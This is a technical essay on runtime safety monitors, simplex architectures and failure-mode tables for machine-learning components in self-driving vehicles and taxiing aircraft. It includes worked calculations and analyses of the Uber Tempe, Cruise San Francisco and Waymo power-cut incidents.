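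3. A decision rule runs many times a second. It predicts where the complex controller's next command would take the machine. If that state is in the recoverable set, the command goes through. If not, the simple controller takes over.

The safety proof works one step at a time. The machine starts in the recoverable set, and every command the rule accepts keeps it there, so the simple controller can always take over, whatever commands the complex one sends.

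The proof also requires the decision rule to have the machine's true current state. That requirement was easy to meet when the state came from a speedometer, but in the taxiing aircraft the untrusted network estimates the position. Collins therefore needed separate position estimates. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, note that in general, traditional monitors check a system's decisions but often rely on its perception without checking it.

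The recoverable set depends on what the backup can do. Bansal, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic Redundancy*, note that nobody has built a simple controller that can do everything a self-driving car does without copying most of the original software. Their safety layer only has to reach a safe state. They run it on separate hardware, separate processor cores or a separate virtual machine, so that a crash in the complex software can't stop it.

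Other designs correct the command instead of switching controllers. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses an aircraft with a filter that replaces a neural network's unsafe command with the closest safe one. Another monitor can hand control to a safety pilot.

The aviation industry has a standard for these arrangements, ASTM F3269. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explained the thinking behind it in *ASTM F3269*, when a second revision was under way. Cofer describes the long-term aim as letting manufacturers change the complex software without recertifying the aircraft. That would be very convenient for developers who often retrain a network, but the monitor may be worse at catching the retrained network's new mistakes.

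### An alarm before the braking distance is used up

Suppose the shuttle bus is travelling at 15 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It can stop for a person in its path if

d ≥ v × t + v² / (2a)

where d is the distance to the person when the network first goes wrong, v is the speed, a is the deceleration and t is the total delay before the brakes act. The delay includes the monitor's own decision time. Braking takes 22.5 metres. If the network loses track of a person 30 metres ahead, the bus can cover only 7.5 metres first, which takes half a second.

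| Total delay | Distance left when the brakes act | Speed on reaching the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 22.5 m | 0 |
| 0.8 s | 18 m | 24 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 15 m | 31 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 7.5 m | 44 km/h |

At 20 images a second, a monitor that waits for ten suspicious images in a row to avoid false alarms uses all of the half second available.

If the bus slows to half its speed early, it needs only 5.6 metres to brake and has 3.25 seconds to react instead of 0.5. The taxiing aircraft's SLOW command exists for the same reason.

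On a real road, the time left before an emergency manoeuvre would come too late changes from moment to moment. The software in *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) recalculates this time, which the paper calls the "last safe intervention time".

### What monitors watch

Checks for broken hardware miss the cause of most events in which an automated driving system has to give up control. Hanselaar and colleagues cite a study of test drives that attributed 14% of these events to faults and 69% to functional insufficiencies, in which nothing was broken. Monitors for functional insufficiencies differ mainly in what they check.

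**Unfamiliar input.** An anomaly monitor compares each image with the training data. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a car in a car park approached a person lying on the ground. The monitor flagged the unusual posture and triggered an emergency stop. After the researchers retrained the perception network on the recording, the monitor raised no alarm in the next test because the scene had become familiar. Avoiding the person then depended on the network alone. The evaluation was qualitative and gave no detection or false-alarm rates.

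Ferreira and colleagues stress that a network may still classify an unfamiliar image correctly. It may also misclassify an ordinary one. They put the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, at close to 91% on test images assumed to come from the same source as the training images. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar input would therefore not flag the roughly 9% of images that the network misclassifies.

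**The network's own uncertainty.** Networks usually attach a confidence score to each output, and a monitor can raise an alarm when the score is low. Ferreira and colleagues warn that designers can't use these scores as they are, because networks can give wrong outputs high scores. The shuttle's wrong angle at the roadworks had a high score, so this monitor would not have raised an alarm.

**Disagreement between models.** Aslam and colleagues also put a box with a picture of a car on it in front of their test car. The camera network labelled the box a truck, while the lidar network found some points but no vehicle. The monitor detected the mismatch and stopped the car.

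For the pairs of small letter-reading networks trained on separate images, disagreement would catch at least 38% of the first network's errors, as calculated earlier. In the same data, the second network was wrong on about 4.4% of the images that the first got right, which gives a rough false-alarm rate.

**Physical plausibility.** A rule-based check can reject a planned path that leaves the road, runs a red light or comes too close to another vehicle. *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) added such checks to a learned planner and replaced each rejected path with the most similar one that passed. The table shows events per 1,000 simulated miles, where a "collision" includes coming within 5 centimetres of something.

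| | Planner alone | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling behind a human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The checks removed 95% of collisions, and the car braked harshly less often. But passiveness, where the car is much slower than the human driver in the recording and has fallen behind, rose by 29.5%.

The simulation took its surroundings from the recorded output of the car's perception system. If that system had missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian would also have been missing from the planner's input, the checks and the collision count. The 95% figure is therefore evidence about bad plans made from a correct list of objects. Hanselaar and colleagues list this as the main weakness of any monitor that uses the same model of the surroundings as the planner.

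### Filling in the detection column

The shuttle's failure table had nothing in the detection column for the wrong angle. An analyst can list a monitor there, and the monitor's measured detection rate can count towards diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the system's checks detect. But the analyst can't use the same detection rate for every row.

| Failure | Monitor | Coverage the evidence supports |
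|---|---|---|
| The planner chooses a path that hits a detected object | Plausibility checks | About 95%, in simulation |
| The network is wrong on an unfamiliar image | Anomaly monitor | No measured rate |
| The network is wrong and reports low confidence | Uncertainty score | No measured rate |
| The network is confidently wrong on an ordinary-looking image | A different network or sensor | The measured share of errors that the second one gets right |

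An alarm counts toward a monitor's coverage only if it comes in time to brake. If a monitor detects 95% of dangerous errors but detects a fifth of those too late, its coverage is 76%.

Even a monitor with good coverage may miss too many failures. Suppose the shuttle's network computes a dangerous angle once in 10,000 hours, which is 100,000 FIT (failures per billion hours). A monitor with 99% coverage leaves 1,000 FIT. Adding both numbers to the hardware totals from the original table gives a single-point fault metric of 99.07%, which passes the strictest target, but the remaining 1,000 FIT is still a hundred times the limit on how often failures may violate the safety goal. Because a frequent failure with a good monitor can pass the metric's target and still exceed this limit, an auditor should check the remaining rate first.

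Diagnostic coverage doesn't measure false alarms. The shuttle's network processes 72,000 images an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flags one image in 1,000 would raise 72 false alarms an hour. To limit needless stops to one per 100 hours, it could wrongly flag only one image in 7.2 million. Requiring several alarms in a row before stopping would allow a higher error rate per image but delay the response.

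Needless stops can also hurt people. If the monitor stops the bus for no reason once every 10 hours, and one in 100,000 of those stops causes a serious rear-end crash, the monitor adds 1,000 FIT. NASA's preliminary recommendations for civil aviation require that a runtime assurance scheme not introduce safety hazards itself. The failure table should therefore have a row for "monitor stops the bus when nothing is wrong".

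### Blind spots shared with the network

The probability that a dangerous error gets through is

P(undetected error) = P(network wrong) × P(monitor silent | network wrong)

It is easy to underestimate the share of a network's dangerous errors that a monitor misses. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of errors in a laboratory test. On the road, 90% of the network's dangerous errors are like those in the test, but the other 10% are caused by low sun, which also makes the monitor miss 90% of them. Overall, the monitor misses 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 90%, or about 10%, so its coverage is about 90% rather than the 99% measured in the test.

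A monitor can fail together with the network it checks even if they don't share a sensor. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists hidden or obscured centreline markings among the causes of a taxiing aircraft leaving its path. Collins' vision monitor relies on the same painted line as the network, so a misleading line could cause errors in both. The vision monitor also resets the GPS position, so a bad reset would pass the error to the GPS monitor too. An auditor who counted three independent position estimates would therefore overstate the redundancy. Bad training data affected only the network, because the three position monitors use conventional algorithms. The demonstrations with badly trained networks therefore tested the case in which the monitors were most independent of the network.

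A controller and its monitor can also share a weakness to unusual viewpoints. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) calculated the starting positions from which TaxiNet would steer the aircraft into failure. The network was especially unsafe near the runway's edges, and it behaved differently on the two sides because the camera sits on one wing. A vision monitor that uses the same camera would have the same lopsided view near the edges, where the aircraft has the least room to stop.

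### Letting the safety layer use the network's output

Designers normally forbid a safety layer from using anything that a learned component produces. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) argue that this rule is sometimes too strict. They start from Perception Simplex, an earlier design in which a conventional lidar program looks for obstacles that the neural network has missed. The program is certain to detect any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the program.

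That guarantee limits how fast the shuttle can travel. If k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres, the program will detect an obstacle half a metre high from 20 metres away. Given its brakes and a total delay of 0.8 seconds, the shuttle can go no faster than 38 km/h and still stop in time. For an obstacle 30 centimetres high, the limit drops to 24 km/h.

Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it may brake for a car parked beside the road. Synergistic Simplex adds the network's lane estimates, so it brakes hard only for obstacles in the vehicle's own lane and just releases the throttle for those in the next lane.

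The new theorem covers the case in which the network misses an obstacle but gets the lanes right. It states that the missed obstacle still can't cause an unsafe action, provided that lane detection and obstacle detection are independent. If both are wrong, the protection weakens. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error leads to an unsafe action, f₂ the same probability for a missed obstacle, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. The probability of an unsafe action is then

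- with no safety layer: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂
- with Perception Simplex: f₁
- with Synergistic Simplex: f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

Bansal and colleagues call the increase over Perception Simplex marginal, but its size depends on the values of f₁, f₂ and f₃. If f₁ is 0.1, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, the three probabilities are 91%, 10% and about 51%.

How often lane and obstacle detection are wrong together matters just as much, and the theorem's independence condition doesn't limit it. The condition requires only that neither function use the other's output. Both can work from the same images and still meet it, and in the experiment a single network did both. Low sun could make that network miss a stopped car and also misplace the lane. The lidar program would then detect the car, put it in the next lane and not brake. With the same invented numbers, the new link adds an unsafe action in 0.4% of missed obstacles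 if lane detection is wrong for 1% of them, and in 12% if it is wrong for 30%.

The proof for Perception Simplex also assumes that the safety layer never fails. Bansal and colleagues drop that assumption for the new design because the safety layer now uses learned outputs. But their result of exactly zero still holds only if lane errors alone can make the safety layer fail. They also assume that every sensor works and every obstacle stands still. They note that the guarantee extends to obstacles moving away, but it does not cover others, such as a child running into the road.

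The tests of the design used a driving simulator, in clear daylight without traffic, with ten runs in each condition. They imitated a missed obstacle by replaying the commands the network had given on an empty road.

| | Obstacle in the vehicle's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: runs that reached the end |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
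| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 |

Perception Simplex stopped needlessly in nine of ten runs, or three of ten when it had lane information. Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety, because a system that crashed in a quarter of such encounters would still have about a 6% chance of completing ten without a crash. The case for safety therefore rests on the proof and its assumptions.

The safety layer can also send information about the missed obstacle back to the planner, so that the planner can steer around it. In a separate simulation with this link, the vehicle finished its route in 29 of 39 runs.

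### Switching to another driver instead of stopping

Stopping is a poor backup in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing. Hanselaar and colleagues' Safety Shell therefore runs several complete driving channels, each with its own model of the surroundings and its own planner. It checks every channel's planned path against every channel's model, so an obstacle that one channel misses can still count against that channel's path if another channel detects it.

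The shell normally uses the preferred channel, such as the one with the smoothest ride. If that channel's path looks dangerous, the shell can wait briefly for the channel to correct it and then switch to a safe alternative. It makes an emergency manoeuvre only if no channel has a safe path and the last safe time to intervene is close.

In numerical simulations, the Safety Shell was at least as safe as the alternatives and kept automated driving available more of the time. A false obstacle in one channel is less disruptive than one in a simple monitor, because a full planner can change lanes, while an emergency brake can only stop the car. The design requires two or more complete driving systems. If no channel detects a person in the road, every path through that person passes the check, and the shell chooses the most comfortable one.

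## Driverless-car incidents in Tempe and San Francisco

Investigators have published detailed accounts of two accidents in which an automated car hit a pedestrian although its equipment was working. An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco stalled Waymo robotaxis. The failure-table rows in this section are reconstructions from the published accounts, not the companies' own tables.

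### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An operator was in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the impact from the car's recorded data.

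The car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its software merged their data into a single list of objects. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. At the car's speed of 44 mph (71 km/h), stopping takes about 30 metres.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
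| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated the woman as a new object with no known speed, even though she had been walking towards the car's lane the whole time.

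Even if the software had kept her past positions, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had lasted long enough for the software to have some of those positions, and it still predicted that she would travel along the next lane. The right label might not have been enough either, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's speed, but only if the label stayed the same.

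Unstable labels are an expected error in a learned component. Discarding the history and leaving out jaywalkers were ordinary design choices that a reviewer could have found by reading the design. Uber also knew about the hazard. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers.

### Backups that Uber delayed or switched off

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then took no action for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not sound an alert when the delay began.

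After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

An operator could hardly have used that second to stop. The car was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began and needed about 21 metres to stop under full braking, so the operator would have had roughly a tenth of a second to react.

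Removing the delay alone would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph, by a rough calculation that ignores lag in the brakes, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. The software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and took 1.4 seconds to reach that rate. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let braking build up four times as fast. Together, those changes would have reduced the impact speed to between 20 and 25 mph.

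The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber disabled whenever Uber's own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system prevented the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. It would have started to brake before Uber's software recognised the emergency.

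Volvo had a stake in that result, but an independent track test supports it. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. Uber and Volvo solved both technical problems after the crash, so the two systems could run together.

That left the operator as the only backup. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. It also criticised Uber for rarely checking on its operators and for cutting the crew from two people to one about five months earlier.

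| Status | Failure and cause | Detection | Compensation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the design | Software misjudges a hazard | Operator sees the hazard | Operator brakes or steers | None |
| Missing | A person's label keeps changing, so the software doesn't predict that she will cross | Software, 1.2 seconds before impact | Factory braking is off, Uber's braking is delayed and the operator isn't watching | Death of a pedestrian |

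An auditor would need a realistic detection rate for the operator in the first row. Research cited by the NTSB shows that people become worse at noticing an automated system's failures as the failures become rarer. A rate measured in a short trial with frequent failures would therefore be too high for a car that rarely fails. Improving the software can also make the operator less likely to catch its remaining failures, and a table with separate rows for the two would not show this dependence.

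### A robotaxi that moved with a pedestrian underneath

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of an unoccupied Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. Cruise commissioned a technical review from the engineering firm Exponent and a review of its conduct from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the two reviews into one timeline, measured from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

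1. At 7.7 seconds before impact, the woman was crossing the robotaxi's lane. The software predicted that she would be out of the way in time, and the car kept accelerating.
2. At 4.8 seconds before, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The software did not consider collisions between other road users.
3. The Nissan hit her at 2.9 seconds before, and the robotaxi stopped tracking her reliably about a second later.
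4. At 0.78 seconds before, she entered the robotaxi's lane. Braking immediately would have avoided her completely, but the software did not send a braking command for another half a second.
5. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. Its collision detector reported an impact on the side of the car.
6. The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after impact. One-twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

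The collision detector relied on the objects the software had been tracking just before impact. The software had lost track of the woman, who was by then so close to the car that its body hid much of her from the lidar. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that an error about the car's location also contributed to its decision to move.

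Cruise had programmed the car to travel up to 100 feet (30 metres) to find a place to stop. It stopped sooner because it made a second mistake, wrongly diagnosing a failed wheel-speed sensor. One wheel was spinning against the woman's leg at a different speed from the others, and the car's self-test reported this as a sensor failure, according to a passage of the Quinn Emanuel report in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was ...*. The error probably kept the car from dragging her much farther.

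Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so the problems in the Cruise crash were functional insufficiencies under ISO 21448. A machine-learning model predicted that the woman would be out of the way, and the car lost track of her because of a perception error. Cruise's engineers had chosen not to consider collisions between other road users, to infer the side of an impact from tracked objects, and to let the car move again without waiting.

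### When pulling over is the hazard

Pulling over is a sensible response to a light knock on the side, because a car that stops in traffic can cause another crash. The industry calls the resulting stop a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal.

| Status | Failure and cause | Detection | Response | Effect |
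|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the design | Another vehicle knocks the side of the car | Collision detector | Pull over | Car clears the lane |
| Missing | Collision detector reports a side impact when a person is under the car | None before the car moves | Pull over | Car drags the person |

The first row is correct for the event it describes. But the car's response depended on the detector's output, and the detector relied on the same tracking that had lost the woman. One perception error therefore contributed to both the collision and the wrong response. An auditor should give each automatic response its own row, include "happens when it shouldn't" as a failure mode, and check what information triggers the response.

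If dragging a person does 10,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane for ten seconds, the car should move immediately rather than wait only when the chance that someone is under it is below about one in 10,000. The robotaxi had just recorded a pedestrian being hit a few feet away and then disappearing, so its engineers could not reasonably have assumed such a low probability.

Waiting would also have let remote staff help. Cruise's remote-assistance contractors in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already moving. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move.

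Some Cruise employees considered it unrealistic to expect software to track a pedestrian through a collision like this. That may be a fair defence of the first impact, although Exponent found that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved. It doesn't justify pulling over afterwards, because the car didn't need to track the pedestrian to stay still after an unexplained impact.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles on 7 November 2023. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise acknowledged that its cars might pull over when this "is not the desired post-collision response". The company had been slow to draw regulators' attention to the problem, and outside auditors can't correct a failure table if nobody tells them about the failure. The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise filed with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024), found that more than 100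 employees knew about the dragging before the company's first meetings with officials. Cruise played or tried to play the full video at those meetings but did not point out the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some of the officials from seeing it clearly.

### A power cut that reached the whole fleet

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Nearly a third of the city lost power, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. Police officers and firefighters directed traffic by hand, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home.

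Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), a Waymo statement republished by CleanTechnica, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm its decision before it proceeds. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

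By this account, the cars generally recognised the dark signals, but staff did not have enough time to handle the cars' requests. Uncertainty in a learned component may have triggered some of these requests, but the designers chose to send them all to a shared team.

The effect on waiting times can be large. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and 20 remote staff, and each request takes a minute to answer. These numbers are invented, not Waymo's.

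| | Normal day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time between one car's requests | 5 hours | 6 minutes |
| Share of staff time in use | 13% | 100% |
| Average time until a car gets its answer | 1 minute | 34 minutes |
| Share of the fleet waiting | 0.3% | 85% |

The 34-minute wait follows from the staff's capacity. Twenty people can answer 20 requests a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer once every 40 minutes on average. The car drives for six of those minutes and waits for the other 34. Answering every request without a queue would take at least 114 staff.

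On a normal day, the probability that more than 20 cars need help at once is about one in a trillion, so an analyst who assumed that cars request help independently would have considered the support team far larger than necessary. That assumption fails in a power cut, when every car in the area has the same reason to request help. The dark traffic signals are the shared cause, and the common software and support team are the coupling factors.

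| Level | Failure and cause | Detection | Compensation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One car | Car is unsure at a dark signal | Car's own software | Remote staff confirm | Short delay |
| Fleet | Power cut makes many cars unsure at once | Growing queue of requests | None once all the staff are busy | Cars block junctions |

A table for one car would contain only the first row, and that row would be correct. Stopping to ask is safe for a single car but becomes a hazard when dozens do it at the same junctions. Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

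Waymo had its fleet pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). It also announced a software update to make the cars cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out, and promised to improve its emergency procedures.

The update should reduce requests for help, but cars will also make more decisions without a human check. If the new rule is wrong for some type of junction, every car will make the same mistake there. An auditor could ask Waymo to test the update on recordings of the junctions where its cars had requested help, and compare the new decisions with the answers staff gave.

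The auditor should also ask what a car does if nobody answers. It could wait 30 seconds and then park out of the way without staff, but the Cruise accident shows that it would first have to establish that moving is safe. A longer power cut might also disable the mobile network, and the cars would then lose their remote backup however many people were on duty.

### Tesla's check on its own visibility

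Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) (FSD), relies on the driver to take over when it can't handle a situation. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. Tesla also added a "degradation detection system" that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA began investigating poor-visibility crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in October 2024, and on 18 March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The engineering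 analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Just Auto reports that the agency is examining whether six more crashes are related. NHTSA has not concluded that the system is defective.

If the allegation is correct, glare disables both the driving software and the check on it. Without radar, the check presumably has to use the cameras' own images to detect that they are impaired. The same glare or fog can also make it harder for the driver to see, although a driver watching the road should notice the poor visibility.

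Tesla told NHTSA that an update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes. This is weak evidence about how well the update works, because even if the nine were a random sample of the old system's failures, the true share of failures it might have affected could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%. Tesla also described gaps in its data that NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

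Crash records can't show the detector's diagnostic coverage, because they leave out cases where a warning worked and no crash occurred. Calculating it requires counts of the degraded scenes the detector caught and missed on a representative set of drives.

In a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked Tesla for those counts for two versions of the detector, along with the number of false alarms. It also asked how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the training data, and how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. Tesla turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and NHTSA asked whether the company had tested how this affected drivers' ability to respond. It gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to reply.

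## Failure tables adapted to machine learning

NHTSA asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in its training data. A standard failure table has no place for that question, because its rows start from the parts of the finished machine and the training set isn't one of them. Several groups have therefore redesigned the table for learned components. To be useful in a redundancy audit, a new table should reveal causes that two channels share and require engineers to show that their detection methods work.

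### An FMEA of the training process

Factories already use a version of the method called process FMEA, which lists the steps in making a part, such as drilling and welding, and the ways each step can go wrong. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies it to making a neural network. Five of the paper's six authors work for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and the sixth works for the testing company TÜV Rheinland. The paper divides the work into eleven steps and lists several failures for each, with possible mitigations. The table gives one example per step.

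| Step | Failure | Suggested mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | Engineers request too little data | Define the problem clearly |
| 2. Collect data | The data are incomplete | Sample varied scenes, including rare ones |
| 3. Ingest data (import them into storage) | Delays leave the model with outdated data | Check the data's integrity |
| 4. Validate data | Nobody notices anomalies | Run automatic checks for outliers, gaps and duplicates |
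| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values biases the model | Standardise the cleaning procedure |
| 6. Train model | The model fits its training data too closely | Compare results across subsets of the data |
| 7. Tune model | The tuned model does badly on new data | Test it on separate data |
| 8. Analyse model | Engineers rely on a single score | Use several measures |
| 9. Deploy model | Integration masks the model's failures | Set performance thresholds |
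| 10. Validate model | The test data derive from other data in the project | Collect an independent test set |
| 11. Analyse feedback | Performance drifts unnoticed | Monitor for drift |

The template keeps the severity, occurrence and detection scores of a standard process FMEA. Its failure modes, causes and controls are already filled in, so a team can use it as a checklist. Some of the controls are a weak match for the problems they are paired with. For example, the template pairs late data with an integrity check, which doesn't prevent the delay.

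In Torc's June 2025 presentation, *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, the speakers gave a good reason for examining every step. An analyst who traces a dangerous error to a network may just recommend better training data, even if the images were fine and the error came from a systematic mistake by the people labelling them. Oddly, labelling isn't one of the eleven steps, and the paper discusses it only in an example under preprocessing.

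### From missing images to the steering motor

The shuttle bus's wrong steering angle at the roadworks could have arisen because the engineers never recorded a road whose lane markings had been ground off. In the row below, the step, failure mode and control come from Schmitt and colleagues, and the other entries apply them to the fictional shuttle.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | 2. Collect data |
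| Failure mode | Incomplete data |
| Cause | The recording drives passed no ground-off markings |
| Current control | Diverse and representative sampling |
| Effect on the network | It treats the scar in the road as a lane marking |
| Effect on the actuator | Both controllers request 2° left, and motor A turns the wheels |
| Effect on the bus | It moves 1.3 metres sideways in the first second |

This row lists a cause of the wrong angle that engineers can look for before the bus leaves the depot. But "diverse and representative sampling" is an aim, which the team has to turn into a check. If ground-off markings occur about once in 2,000 kilometres and the team records 3,000 kilometres, the recordings have a 22% chance of containing none. Even one or two examples probably wouldn't be enough to learn from. Collecting 200 by chance would take about 400,000 kilometres, so it would be cheaper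 to ask the road authority where the roadworks are.

The scores are harder to transfer. According to Torc, severity ratings come from the FMEA of the whole vehicle, and occurrence ratings are passed up to it. This works well for severity, since the wrong angle already had a 10, but not for occurrence, because the two tables count different things. If one training run in five lacks roadworks, one release in five has the defect, and so does every bus with that release. This is different from the network being wrong in a fifth of its driving hours.

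The detection rating also changes meaning when it covers checks made before release. A team might rate detection 2 because a script counts the roadworks images before training starts. With a severity of 10 and an occurrence of 5, the risk priority number is 100, down from 500 when detection was rated 10. A company that acts only on numbers above 100 would ignore the row. Yet if the network still misreads an unusual set of roadworks, nothing on the bus will detect the error. The table needs separate columns for detection before release and detection on the road.

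Schmitt and colleagues offer no measurements of whether the method works. They write that a proof of concept is still to come, and in the 2025 presentation they called the paper "really conceptual". Torc had by then spent several months trying the method on one of its models, but the speakers gave no results. They also stressed that the method doesn't replace a hazard analysis or determine how rigorous the mitigations must be. A fair trial would be to plant known defects in a training pipeline and compare how many a team finds with and without the template.

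### Do learned components need new failure modes?

Salay and colleagues see a learned component's failure as an ordinary incorrect output that needs no new kind of analysis. They could still accept most of Torc's table, because they distinguish failures from the faults that cause them. They agree that faults in a training set, a learning algorithm or a network's layout are specific to machine learning, and they want ISO 26262 to require tools for finding them. Other faults only seem specific to machine learning, such as a random change to a connection in a working network, which is caused by a conventional fault in the software that runs the network.

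The opposing case is that ordinary analysis leaves little to write under cause, rate and detection, as with the shuttle's wrong angle. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives a longer chain of causes:

1. The training data or the model's design has a limitation.
2. The trained model therefore has an insufficiency, such as not recognising ground-off markings.
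3. A triggering condition exposes it. Here, the bus reaches the roadworks.
4. The model gives a wrong output.
5. Later processing, such as a plausibility check, fails to compensate, and the machine does something unsafe.

The third step makes the rate difficult to state. In Burton's formulation, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ P(i) for inputs that break the safety requirement / Σ P(i) for all inputs within the operating conditions

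where P(i) is how often input i occurs. Imagine that the shuttle's network is wrong in 10% of scenes with ground-off markings and in one in a million of all others. In a town where one scene in 10,000 has such markings, it fails 11 times per million scenes. In a town where one in 100 does, the same network fails about 1,000 times per million. Burton points out that nobody can fully describe how often each input occurs in a setting as complex as road traffic, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

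Failure rates depend on operating conditions for both hardware and neural networks. Engineers can look up the adjustment for a hardware part's environment in a handbook, but no handbook lists the scenes in which a particular network is likely to fail.

"Incorrect output" is also too coarse a category for some components. According to Schmitt and colleagues, Salay and two co-authors applied an FMEA to a classifier from automated driving in 2019. A classifier that chooses between "pedestrian", "bicycle", "vehicle", "other" and "nothing" can make 20 different mistakes, and their effects differ greatly. Reporting a pedestrian as "nothing" can lead to a collision, while reporting a pedestrian where there is nothing causes needless braking. In Tempe, the software treated a walking woman as stationary because it had classified her as "other".

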